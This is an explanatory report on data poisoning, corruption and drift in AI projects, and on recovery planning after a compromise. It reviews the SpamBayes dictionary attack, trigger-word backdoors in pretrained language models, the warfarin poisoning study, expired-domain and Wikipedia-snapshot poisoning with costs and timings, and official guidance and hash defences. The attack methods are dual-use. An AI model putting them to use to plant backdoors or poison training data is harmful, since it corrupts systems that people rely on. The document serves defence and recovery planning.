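# Data risks and recovery planning for AI projects: poisoning, corruption and what to do after a compromise

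## What an AI data plan protects and how data goes wrong

A data plan is the document in which an AI project records what data it uses, where the data come from, what could go wrong with them and how the project would recover. Projects need one because most AI systems today learn from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, developers give a program thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match theirs. The finished set of parameters is the model. Because the filter's rules come from the examples and not from the developers, anyone who changes the examples can change the rules without editing the program.

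### How data pass through a project

A company building a spam filter for its own staff, for example, starts by collecting messages from its mail server, and may add a public archive of old emails. People then label each message as spam or legitimate. Cleaning removes duplicates and broken files, which leaves the company with a second copy of the data that differs from the first. Engineers train the model on the cleaned copy and save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and training state at one moment, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Many projects shorten this stage by downloading a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large general collection, and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on their own data. To test the model, engineers keep back some messages as a test set and use grading code to compare the model's answers with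 the labels. The company then deploys the model to filter live mail.

Data keep arriving after that. When staff press a "not spam" button, the company logs the correction and trains next week's version of the filter on the log. Other systems use a retrieval store, a collection of documents that a model was not trained on but searches and reads when it answers. If the company adds a chatbot for questions about office policy, it keeps the policy documents in such a store, and editing one can change the chatbot's answers the same day.

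| Step | What the plan protects | What damage does |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw data | Every later copy inherits the fault |
| Labelling | Labels | The model learns a wrong answer from a sound message |
| Cleaning | Cleaned copies and the scripts that make them | One script error can spoil thousands of records while the raw data stay intact |
| Training | Checkpoints and downloaded models | The model misbehaves although the project's own data are sound |
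| Testing | Test sets and grading code | A bad model passes, or a good one fails |
| Deployment and after | The released model, retrieval stores and feedback logs | Answers change at once, or at the next round of training |

After an incident, a project uses its test sets and grading code to judge whether a repaired model works. An attacker who can edit them can make a failed repair look like a success. They are easy to neglect because the model isn't trained on them. Feedback logs are training data that outsiders write, but they are also easy to neglect because they look like customer service records.

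### Poisoning, corruption and drift

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing data so that a system that trains on it or consults it behaves as the attacker wants. Data corruption is unintended damage to data or to a model's parameters, for example from a hardware fault or a software error. Data drift happens when the data a deployed system receives changes over time until it no longer resembles the training data, even though nothing has been damaged. For example, an unchanged spam filter gets worse when spammers move from fake pharmacies to fake parcel notices.

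The right response depends on what went wrong. After corruption, a project repairs the machine or script at fault and restores an intact copy. After poisoning, it also has to find and close the attacker's way in, or the next batch of data will be poisoned too. After drift, it has to collect new data, because restoring an older copy would only bring back data that no longer fit.

Symptoms alone are a poor guide to which of these has happened. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners abroad, gives a rule of thumb that slow decline suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. This is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but one of the guidance's own examples of drift is abrupt: a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker can also work slowly, and some poisoning causes no decline that ordinary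 monitoring would detect.

### Two ways to poison a spam filter

The simpler kind of attack makes a model worse in general. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried it on SpamBayes, a spam filter popular at the time. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on all the mail it receives, so an attacker can add training data just by sending email.

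SpamBayes gives every word a score. Before smoothing, the score is s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "meeting" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam ones. Its score is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 0.09, which indicates legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire English dictionary, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam. "Meeting" now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. The scores of most other words used in legitimate mail rise in the same way.

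In the experiments, adding 101 such emails to an initial training set of 10,000 was enough to make the filter useless to most people. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that the 1% figure understates how much text the attack added, because dictionaries are long. At 204 attack emails, the added text contained more than six times as many words as the whole original dataset. A project that monitored only the number of messages could miss this, but it would notice if it also monitored their length.

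They also tested a narrower attack, meant to hide a single email from its recipient, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed only 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently.

A backdoor, by contrast, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) put a backdoor into a pretrained language model, then fine-tuned the model on clean emails to make a spam filter, as a victim might. Their triggers were meaningless strings such as "cf" and "mn", and they inserted 30 of them into each spam message they wanted to get through (the messages averaged 328 words).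 The attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, was almost 60%. On ordinary mail the filter's score fell by only 0.2 points, from 99.0 to 98.8, a drop few engineers would investigate.

That result needed access to the victim's fine-tuning data. When the attackers used a different email collection instead, about as many triggered messages got through, but the score on ordinary mail fell to 68.8, which any test would have exposed. Spam was also the hardest of the three tasks they tried. The same method reached a 100% success rate in most settings when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with almost no loss of accuracy. The victim's own data were clean throughout, so the list of things to protect should include downloaded models.

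### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too little and too much, and a wrong dose can kill. Researchers have built models that predict a suitable dose from a patient's age, genes and other medicines. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned such models using a public dataset of 5,700 patients. This was a computer experiment, and no patient received a dose because of it.

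Their attack starts with a set of false patient records. It trains a model on the true and false records together, measures the model's prediction error, shifts the false records in whatever direction increases that error, and repeats until the error stops growing. They call this an availability attack, meaning one that aims to make predictions worse in general. They call an attack an integrity attack if it causes particular errors and leaves other predictions unchanged, as a backdoor does.

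Accounts of the study often misstate its results slightly. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writes that the attack changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%. The phrase comes from the study's own introduction, but the table of results lists quantiles, and 93.49% is the 25th percentile. Read that way, it is the smallest change among the 75% of patients whom the attack affected most, so their average change must be higher. The predicted dose changed by at least 139.31% for half of the patients and by at least 358.89% for a tenth.

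These headline numbers come from an untargeted attack in which false records made up 20% of the training set, although Hershkovitz also presents the case as proof that "small, targeted changes" can mislead a clinical model. Few attackers could supply a fifth of a hospital's data. The result at 8% is more relevant to a real project, and even then the predicted dose changed by 75.06% or more for half of the patients.

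The study also tested a defence called TRIM, which fits a model, sets aside the records that fit worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. In most of the experiments, it brought the error to within 1% of that of a model trained without poison. An older defence did much worse. Nelson and colleagues had protected SpamBayes by measuring how much each new message harmed the filter and leaving out the harmful ones. This works when one email contains a whole dictionary, but Jagielski and colleagues found it unreliable here because each false patient record does only a little harm by itself. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller and colleagues, 2020) tested a modified version of TRIM on warfarin data with 2% false records. The poison still led to unacceptable doses for some patients, but the defence significantly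 reduced their number.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

TRIM looks for bad data by examining their content. Most everyday tools in a data plan only show whether a file has changed and who handled it.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one label among a million produces a code that looks nothing like the old one. A project computes a dataset's hash when it accepts the dataset, then computes it again before each training run and compares the two. It stores the original hash away from the data, because an intruder who can overwrite both leaves no mismatch to find. A digital signature solves part of that problem. The person who approves a dataset signs its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this version. A provenance record is a log of where each piece of data came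 from, who changed it, and which datasets and models used it. The joint guidance recommends a log that lets people add entries but not remove them.

None of these tools can show whether the data were good in the first place. Suppose the dictionary emails reach the company on Monday and it hashes the week's mail on Tuesday. Every later check will succeed as long as the poisoned emails stay unchanged. A signature would add only the name of the person who approved the data. Kurita and colleagues make the same point about downloaded models: a matching checksum shows that the user has the file the publisher released, so the user can trust the file only as much as the publisher. A hash is more useful if the project inspects the dataset first, because later checks can then show that the data haven't changed since the inspection, though they won't reveal any poison the inspection missed.

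Provenance records contain only what a person or program wrote down, so a false statement about a file's origin stays false even in a log that nobody can edit. The records are most useful after the company discovers a problem. Once it knows that one sender's messages were malicious, it can use the records to find which cleaned copies contain them and which versions of the filter trained on those copies.

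### Why restoring a backup may not be enough

When a disk fails, a company restores last night's copy and loses a day's work. A compromised AI project has two further difficulties.

The first is that a model keeps the effect of bad data after the project deletes them. How serious this is depends on the model. SpamBayes stores word counts, so an operator who can identify the 101 dictionary emails can in principle subtract their counts and recover the filter that would have existed without them. This doesn't work for a neural network, the kind of model behind current language systems, because each training step starts from the parameters that all the earlier steps produced, which mixes the influence of any one example with that of every other. The project can train again from the start on clean data, which may be expensive. It can do a rollback, replacing the compromised model with an earlier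 saved version. Or it can try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Hershkovitz describes such repairs after training as immature and costly. Further training on clean data may not work either, since the spam backdoor survived it.

The second difficulty is that a backup made after a compromise contains the compromise. For example, poisoned feedback might enter the log on 1 March and go unnoticed until 15 April. The detection delay, the time between a compromise and its discovery, is then 45 days. If the company keeps nightly backups for only 30 days, every remaining backup contains the poisoned feedback, and the company has lost its clean restore point, the latest saved version that predates the compromise. If it had also kept one copy a month for a year, it could go back to February, but it would lose six weeks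 of legitimate corrections, and the filter would not have been trained on the latest spam. It would also need to know that the trouble began on 1 March and not in January. Backups do not contain that date, but hashes and provenance records may help to establish it.

### How often poisoning happens

Reliable numbers on real attacks are scarce. Hershkovitz builds the memorandum's chapter on "prominent real-world" poisoning around four cases. Two are research demonstrations: the warfarin study and a set of attacks on Wikipedia snapshots and the LAION image dataset. The other two involved real adversaries: the users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016, and the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to those sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The link count is good evidence that somebody placed the material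 where AI developers would collect it, but it does not measure how much any model changed. Four such different cases can show that poisoning is possible and that some people attempt it, but not how often it happens.

Operators of large services are better placed to count attacks, but they seldom publish what they see. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which discusses Google's defences, is an exception. It describes at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". This is first-hand evidence of real attackers using a feedback log, but it is eight years old, covers one service, and gives no figure for how many attempts had any effect.

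Surveys produce much larger numbers. In *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), 26% of 3,001 security staff in Britain and the United States said their organisation had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous year. The answers are self-reported, and ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, commissioned the poll. Only 19% reported ransomware, which gives more reason for doubt. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves by demanding money, whereas competent poisoners try to stay unnoticed, so it would be strange if more organisations had detected poisoning than ransomware. Some respondents may have counted suspicions or ordinary bad data. The 26% is weak evidence of anything beyond widespread concern.

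More recent polls measure worry and readiness. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 3,934 business and technology leaders surveyed by the consultancy PwC felt less prepared for attacks on AI systems than for any other cyber threat. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a finding by the professional association ISACA that 71% of organisations had never run an AI incident response exercise. Without a reliable base rate, a project cannot sensibly put a yearly probability of poisoning in its plan, but it can find out who has write access to each of its datasets and how many weeks a change could go unnoticed.

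## What official guidance asks a data plan to contain

A project can't easily estimate how likely poisoning is, but it can use official advice on what to prepare for. *AI Data Security* is the closest document to a template for a data plan. NSA, CISA and FBI issued it on 22 May 2025 with the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It has detailed advice on keeping bad data out, but much less on what to do once bad data gets in. Other documents fill part of that gap, though most are voluntary.

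### Six stages and three areas of risk

The agencies divide a project into six stages taken from a 2023 framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor. They describe three areas of risk. Supply chain risk, which comes mainly from datasets and models made by others, applies at every stage. Maliciously modified data are a risk from collection onward, and drift is a risk after deployment.

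Incident response planning appears only in the last stage. A project that followed this order literally would write its recovery plan after release, too late to save checkpoints or record sources it had not kept during training.

For the supply chain, NSA and its partners advise a project to inspect each dataset before accepting it, to sign it on arrival, and to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier can honestly certify this without knowing about a backdoor. Web data need more care, since an attacker can buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still links to, or edit a public site just before someone copies it. The agencies suggest that a developer could keep a crawled image and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled datasets for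 now. Read strictly, this would stop most small projects from collecting their own web data but still let them download a model that a larger company had trained on such data. For those models, the agencies mainly want assurances from the developer.

The agencies also discuss missing metadata, statistical bias and accidental duplicates under the heading "maliciously modified data". A data plan should list these problems separately from poisoning, because a duplicated record usually requires only a corrected script, while a planted record requires a search for the person who planted it.

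### The ten practices

The guidance also contains ten general practices. The table groups them by purpose and adds a weakness of each group.

| Purpose | Practices | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show where data came from and whether anyone has changed them | Reliable sources and provenance records; hashes; digital signatures | Poison already in the data when the project accepted them |
| Stop unauthorised people from changing data | Trusted computing infrastructure; data classification and access controls | Insiders with permission, and outsiders who use a feedback button |
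| Keep data secret | Encryption; certified storage; privacy-preserving techniques; secure deletion | Attackers who only need to add data, not read them |
| Find gaps in the other protections | Regular risk assessments | Attacks that the assessors did not consider |

Four of the ten practices mainly keep data secret. They matter for a company that holds staff emails, but encrypting a poisoned dataset doesn't remove the dictionary emails in it. None of the ten practices covers backups.

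Federated learning, one of the privacy practices the agencies recommend, can make poisoning easier. Several organisations each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. This keeps each organisation's records private, but the server combines the changes without access to the data behind them, so an attacker who controls one participant can send changes that contain a backdoor. A project that uses federated learning should therefore list the other participants as possible sources of poisoning.

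### When a check fails

The agencies want projects to cryptographically sign the database that holds their training data. Before each training run, the project should verify the database's certificate, a digital document that ties the signature to its owner. If the check fails, the project should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes, which is the guidance's only explicit instruction for a suspected compromise.

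Suppose the company with the spam filter retrains it every Friday, and the check succeeds on 6 March and fails on 13 March. The company keeps the 6 March filter in service and starts the audit. If nobody has stolen the signing key, the tampering happened between those two dates, so the auditors know to examine that week's changes first, and the 6 March filter is a restore point free of this tampering. The rule keeps the detection delay short for changes inside the database, but it doesn't help with poison that arrived in ordinary mail.

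The agencies do not explain what should follow the audit, including how to choose a version to restore, find models that have already trained on altered entries, or repair those models. They suggest adding clean data until the good examples outnumber the bad as one way to counter poisoning, but note that this "does not apply to an already trained model". It may not work during training either. In later experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text.

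The agencies suggest further training to "undo" some of the statistical bias a project has observed in its model's answers. This doesn't work for backdoors, because a project that doesn't know the trigger has no bad answers to collect.

### Does the speed of a change reveal its cause?

The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow decline suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. They cite no data for it, but argue that attackers often want large effects quickly.

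Harmless changes can be abrupt too. The agencies' own examples of drift include the switch from miles to kilometres and a merger, after which staff use files in new patterns that a security system may mistake for a threat. Those patterns could begin on the day the two companies connect their networks. The rule also leaves out how common each cause is. If a project's data feeds break ten times as often as someone attacks them, and both cause abrupt changes, then ten of every eleven abrupt changes come from breakages.

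An attacker can also imitate drift by adding poisoned data slowly. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, 101 attack emails arriving together raised the score of the word "meeting" from 0.09 to 0.68. If the attacker sends ten a week and the other mail stays the same, the score reaches 0.23 after one week, 0.33 after two, 0.41 after three and 0.67, almost the same level, after ten.

Industrial plants use AI to detect attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because the plant changes over time. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences, explains that an attacker can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack. The joint guidance also recommends regular retraining on recent data to counter drift, so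 an operator who wrongly diagnosed drift and followed that advice would help the attacker.

A dormant backdoor causes no visible change. The spam filter that Kurita and colleagues poisoned lost 0.2 points on ordinary mail, so a monitor that tracked only ordinary mail would have had no noticeable change to classify as fast or slow. NIST's distinction between availability and integrity attacks is more useful here. An availability attack makes the model worse in general, so ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal it. An integrity attack such as a backdoor is much harder to find, so a project needs to check the data and the model as well as track accuracy.

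The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks operators to watch for both sudden and gradual changes that could affect security, and assigns no cause to either. A data plan could adopt that wording and add that nobody should retrain a model in response to an unexplained change until someone has checked what entered the data before the change.

### Recovery plans and a "known good state"

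The British code's recovery provisions also go further than the joint guidance. The code requires system operators, the organisations that run an AI system, to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. It also requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan. It recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state.

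The code requires a recovery plan but, oddly, only recommends the ability to restore anything. A company could write and test a plan, find that every saved model is poisoned, and still meet the requirements as written. The code also doesn't specify how to tell whether a saved state is good, how many old versions to keep, or how long to keep them. A data plan has to specify all three, and the storage time should be based on the longest detection delay the project team considers plausible.

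*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the standards organisation ETSI, is based on the code and repeats the three provisions word for word. It gives them a wider audience but makes them no more precise.

Both documents give better guidance on the records needed for recovery. They say developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all", so they require developers to document where public training data came from. They recommend recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Suppose researchers report that an attacker took over a website on 10 June. A developer whose records show a download from that site on 2 June has little reason to worry, while one who downloaded from it on 15 June knows which files to remove and which models to suspect. A developer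 who recorded only "web images, summer" would have to suspect all of those images and every model trained on them.

Another provision requires an organisation that retires a model to delete the associated data and configuration details securely. This is sensible for privacy, but a company that replaced a poisoned model and deleted everything connected with it would destroy the evidence of how it was poisoned. The data plan should postpone such deletions until the investigation has ended, unless privacy law requires them sooner.

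NIST's poisoning chapter surveys research methods but doesn't require any of them. To repair a model with a known backdoor, it lists pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning. It also describes poison forensics, which traces a bad answer back to the training examples responsible. This could help organisations decide which data to remove, a question the joint guidance leaves open. NIST notes that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and for triggers that always look the same, and that some backdoors survive when a user fine-tunes the last few layers of a network on clean data. The chapter gives no order in which to try the methods and no standard for deciding whether a repair has worked.

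NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, whereas the joint guidance calls two methods of poisoning web data "reasonably straightforward". Both can be right if the difficulty depends on the project. A project that trains on public websites or user feedback has already given outsiders some control. NIST's three real cases all involved systems that kept learning after release: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified them. These three cases support covering feedback logs early in the plan.

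### Responding to a poisoned model, phase by phase

The fullest sequence of steps comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. The summary of its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activities. The more detailed workflow has four because it combines containment with eradication and recovery. The group wrote the framework for language models, retrieval systems and AI agents, but the steps also make sense for the spam filter whose feedback log an attacker poisoned on 1 March and whose owner noticed on 15 April.

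**Preparation** takes place long before March. The company lists its models with their owners and data, makes secure backups, and regularly tests whether it can restore them. It also decides who may take a model offline. In the coalition's example, an AI engineer does the work, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team gives advice. The coalition recommends quarterly exercises and includes data poisoning among its suggested simulations.

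**Detection and analysis** begins on 15 April, when staff complain about spam in their inboxes. The response team collects logs, settings and model versions, and tries to find out whether someone has poisoned the data. The coalition considers it essential that a project can use its provenance record to trace which user inputs entered its training data.

During **containment**, the team saves a copy of the compromised model's parameters before it changes anything. For a chatbot, it would also save the state of the retrieval store. The team then rolls back to the filter from February. It should also suspend the weekly retraining, or Friday's run will poison the filter again. The coalition's lists of containment measures don't include suspending retraining, probably because they focus on language models that an attacker manipulates during use.

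**Eradication and recovery** means finding the root cause, removing the poisoned entries, and either keeping the older model or retraining from a trusted baseline. Many retrieval stores search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each document's meaning, and the team has to rebuild these after removing the bad documents. Before release, the team tries to reproduce the attack on the repaired system and retests its performance. It then restores the service in stages and monitors it more closely than usual.

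**Post-incident activities** include a review within one or two weeks, from which every improvement gets an owner and a deadline.

All of these phases exist in ordinary incident response. A team that cleans up a hacked server also copies the evidence, restores a backup and holds a review. The coalition adds to what the team must copy, replace and test. For example, it asks teams to preserve a model's raw outputs, because the model may answer the same question differently next time and investigators may never see the harmful answer again. It also treats the training data, the model and the retrieval store as separate things to clean, which a team used to servers might overlook.

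The framework is weakest on poisoned training data. The Coalition for Secure AI says every playbook, meaning a prepared procedure for one type of incident, should include containment, eradication and recovery. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data has none of these. In that sample, a program scans the dataset for unusual records, and a person reviews the scores and judges whether poisoning is likely. The sample for an AI agent with poisoned memory also covers isolating the session, alerting the security team, and deleting or relabelling the bad entries. A project that copied the training-data sample into its plan would have no instructions for what to do after finding poison.

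The phrase "trusted baseline" also hides the hardest part of the work, which is to establish when the attack began.

### Which of these documents are binding

Of the documents compared here, only the EU's AI Act is law. Its Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security.

| Document | Version | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, *AI Data Security* | 1.0, May 2025 | Advice |
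| British code of practice | January 2025 | Voluntary |
| ETSI standard | 2.1.1, December 2025 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
| NIST catalogue | March 2025, with small corrections in April | Voluntary |
| Coalition for Secure AI framework | 1.0, October 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Act of 2024, amended in 2026 | Law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet |

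The word "shall" in the ETSI standard does not by itself place a legal duty on companies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but this deadline did not apply to companies. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. This suggests that a company that follows the standard is not presumed to comply with the AI Act, which grants that presumption only for standards that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose. A customer can still make the requirements binding on a supplier by writing the standard into a contract.

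Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI systems for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The company's spam filter would almost certainly fall outside it. The 2024 text requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on training data and pretrained components. It also mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. The duty to respond to and resolve attacks goes beyond anything in the joint guidance, but the article doesn't specify how to do so, and a provider would have to find the steps elsewhere, for instance in the coalition's framework.

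These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, with a second high-risk deadline in August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Mills writes that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same, but does not mention cyber security, so a provider should check Article 15 in the amended Act before relying on the 2024 wording.

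The coalition names three EU laws that already set strict deadlines for reporting certain incidents: the data protection law, the NIS2 directive for critical infrastructure and the DORA regulation for financial firms. Poisoning alone may not trigger these reporting duties, but an intruder who changed the training data may also have read personal information in it. The data plan should therefore name the person who decides, with legal advice, whether to notify a regulator. That person needs to hear of a suspected compromise on the first day.

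## Web image datasets that could be poisoned cheaply, and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

The ETSI standard calls for developers to record both the source of public training data and the date they collected it. The date matters as much as the source for many image datasets, because they list web addresses whose contents can change. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, is a list of about 5.8 billion image addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. The dataset doesn't include the images, so a developer runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever the server returns that day. Two teams that download the images a year apart can therefore end up with different training data. Publishers distribute lists because the images would fill several hundred terabytes and copying other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems.

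Some image datasets are still distributed as labels and web addresses, including Incidents1M, which covers disasters and accidents. *Theia* (2026) describes how one team rebuilt part of it. Many links were dead, and some servers returned an error page under an image's file name. The team's program kept only files that had arrived complete, and tried another address after each failure until it had 100,000 images. This check wouldn't detect a complete image that somebody had substituted for the original.

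### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how an outsider could make such a swap. A website's owner has to keep renewing its domain name. If the owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and control what every address on it returns. The list stays the same, but people who later download the images on it get different ones from those its publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

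To estimate the cost of poisoning, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, working from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling and ranked these by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list of 408 million images, for no more than $60 a year.

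Older lists contained more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

This attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of the visitor's requests to their domains also had to be for that dataset's images. They counted more than 800 downloads over six months. Their server answered every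 request with an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data.

The researchers tested the effect of an attack on their own computers. An attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, so they looked for images that already had a useful caption. For example, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained the word "apple" with one unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images with text to see whether it would label that picture as an apple. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures they tried, although the 1,000 replaced images made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, reject harmless pictures, and succeeded with nine out of ten.

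Sixty dollars buys whatever images are on the cheapest domains, with whatever captions they happen to have, so these results don't quite support the claim that $60 buys a successful attack. For the experiment, Carlini and colleagues needed domains whose images had the right captions, and they allowed themselves up to $1,000. Either sum is small enough that cost would not deter many attackers.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

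Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live site and publishes snapshots instead. At the time of Carlini and colleagues' study, it started copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps any that was present when the article was copied. An attacker can predict when an article will be copied and edit it shortly before, which the researchers call frontrunning poisoning.

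The prediction is simple because the copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at about the same speed each time:

predicted copying time = start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 09:20, and the next one starts at 02:00, the program should reach the article at about 11:20. Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article is copied, so Carlini and colleagues inferred it from the edits that each snapshot included. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of the times they inferred afterwards.

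Carlini and colleagues then used 18 months of edit history to measure how long bad edits last. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker's edit fails if it is made after the article is copied, or if somebody reverts it before then. For each of several lead times, they calculated the probability that an edit to each article would not be reverted before copying, counting zero if the edit might come too late, and averaged the results over all articles. The highest average was 6.5%.

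Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. NSA, CISA and FBI repeat this number as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. Poisoning that much would require editing every article within about a day, and Carlini and colleagues accept that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would prevent this. An attacker who targeted 100 articles could expect to poison six or seven and could try again at the next snapshot. In the 35 other language editions they examined, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions are often easier targets because their snapshots run on a more predictable schedule.

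Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, and by holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors' corrections can be applied before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. An attacker could still choose articles that few people read, or insert subtle falsehoods that editors never notice. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. A project that trains on Wikipedia can get some of this protection itself by waiting for the next snapshot and leaving out any passage that has disappeared from it.

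### Which datasets now publish hashes

The obvious defence against split-view poisoning is for the publisher to add a hash of each image file to the list, so that the download program can discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the attack, and the maintainers of six added hashes to their lists. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download program, an option to check the hashes. The table shows the situation when the study appeared at a security conference in 2024.

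| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Hashes of the image files |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | 2010, 2014 | 6.48%, 4.51% | Yes, before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | No |
| CC3M, Conceptual 12M | 2018, 2021 | 1.04%, 1.19% | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | Added after the study |
| LAION-5B (three lists) | 2022 | 0.29% to 0.55% | Added after the study |
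| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | Only a looser kind that an attacker can fool |
| MMC4, OBELISC, Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.09% to 0.24% | No |

A published hash protects users only if the download program checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that such checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and that three more had come out without hashes since their study first appeared. The reviewers were right that hashing is an old and well-understood defence, but it protects a project downloading one of these lists only if someone has applied it.

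### What hash checks cost

Publishers have a reason to make the hash check optional. A website changes a picture's hash when it resizes, crops or recompresses it, even if no viewer would notice the difference. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for CC3M, a 2018 list of 3.3 million captioned images. When they downloaded the images again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

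Carlini and colleagues also searched CC3M for signs of a real attack. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that had changed owners and now returned different pictures, but the new owner was a speculator showing adverts. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand LAION-400M domains either. A strict check on CC3M would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images and, as far as anyone could tell, stopped no attack. The check could still be useful, since the first real attack might do serious damage, but a project should know how many images it would lose before switching it on.

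A perceptual hash is a code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking images against one would keep most of the recompressed images. COYO-700M uses this looser kind of hash. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

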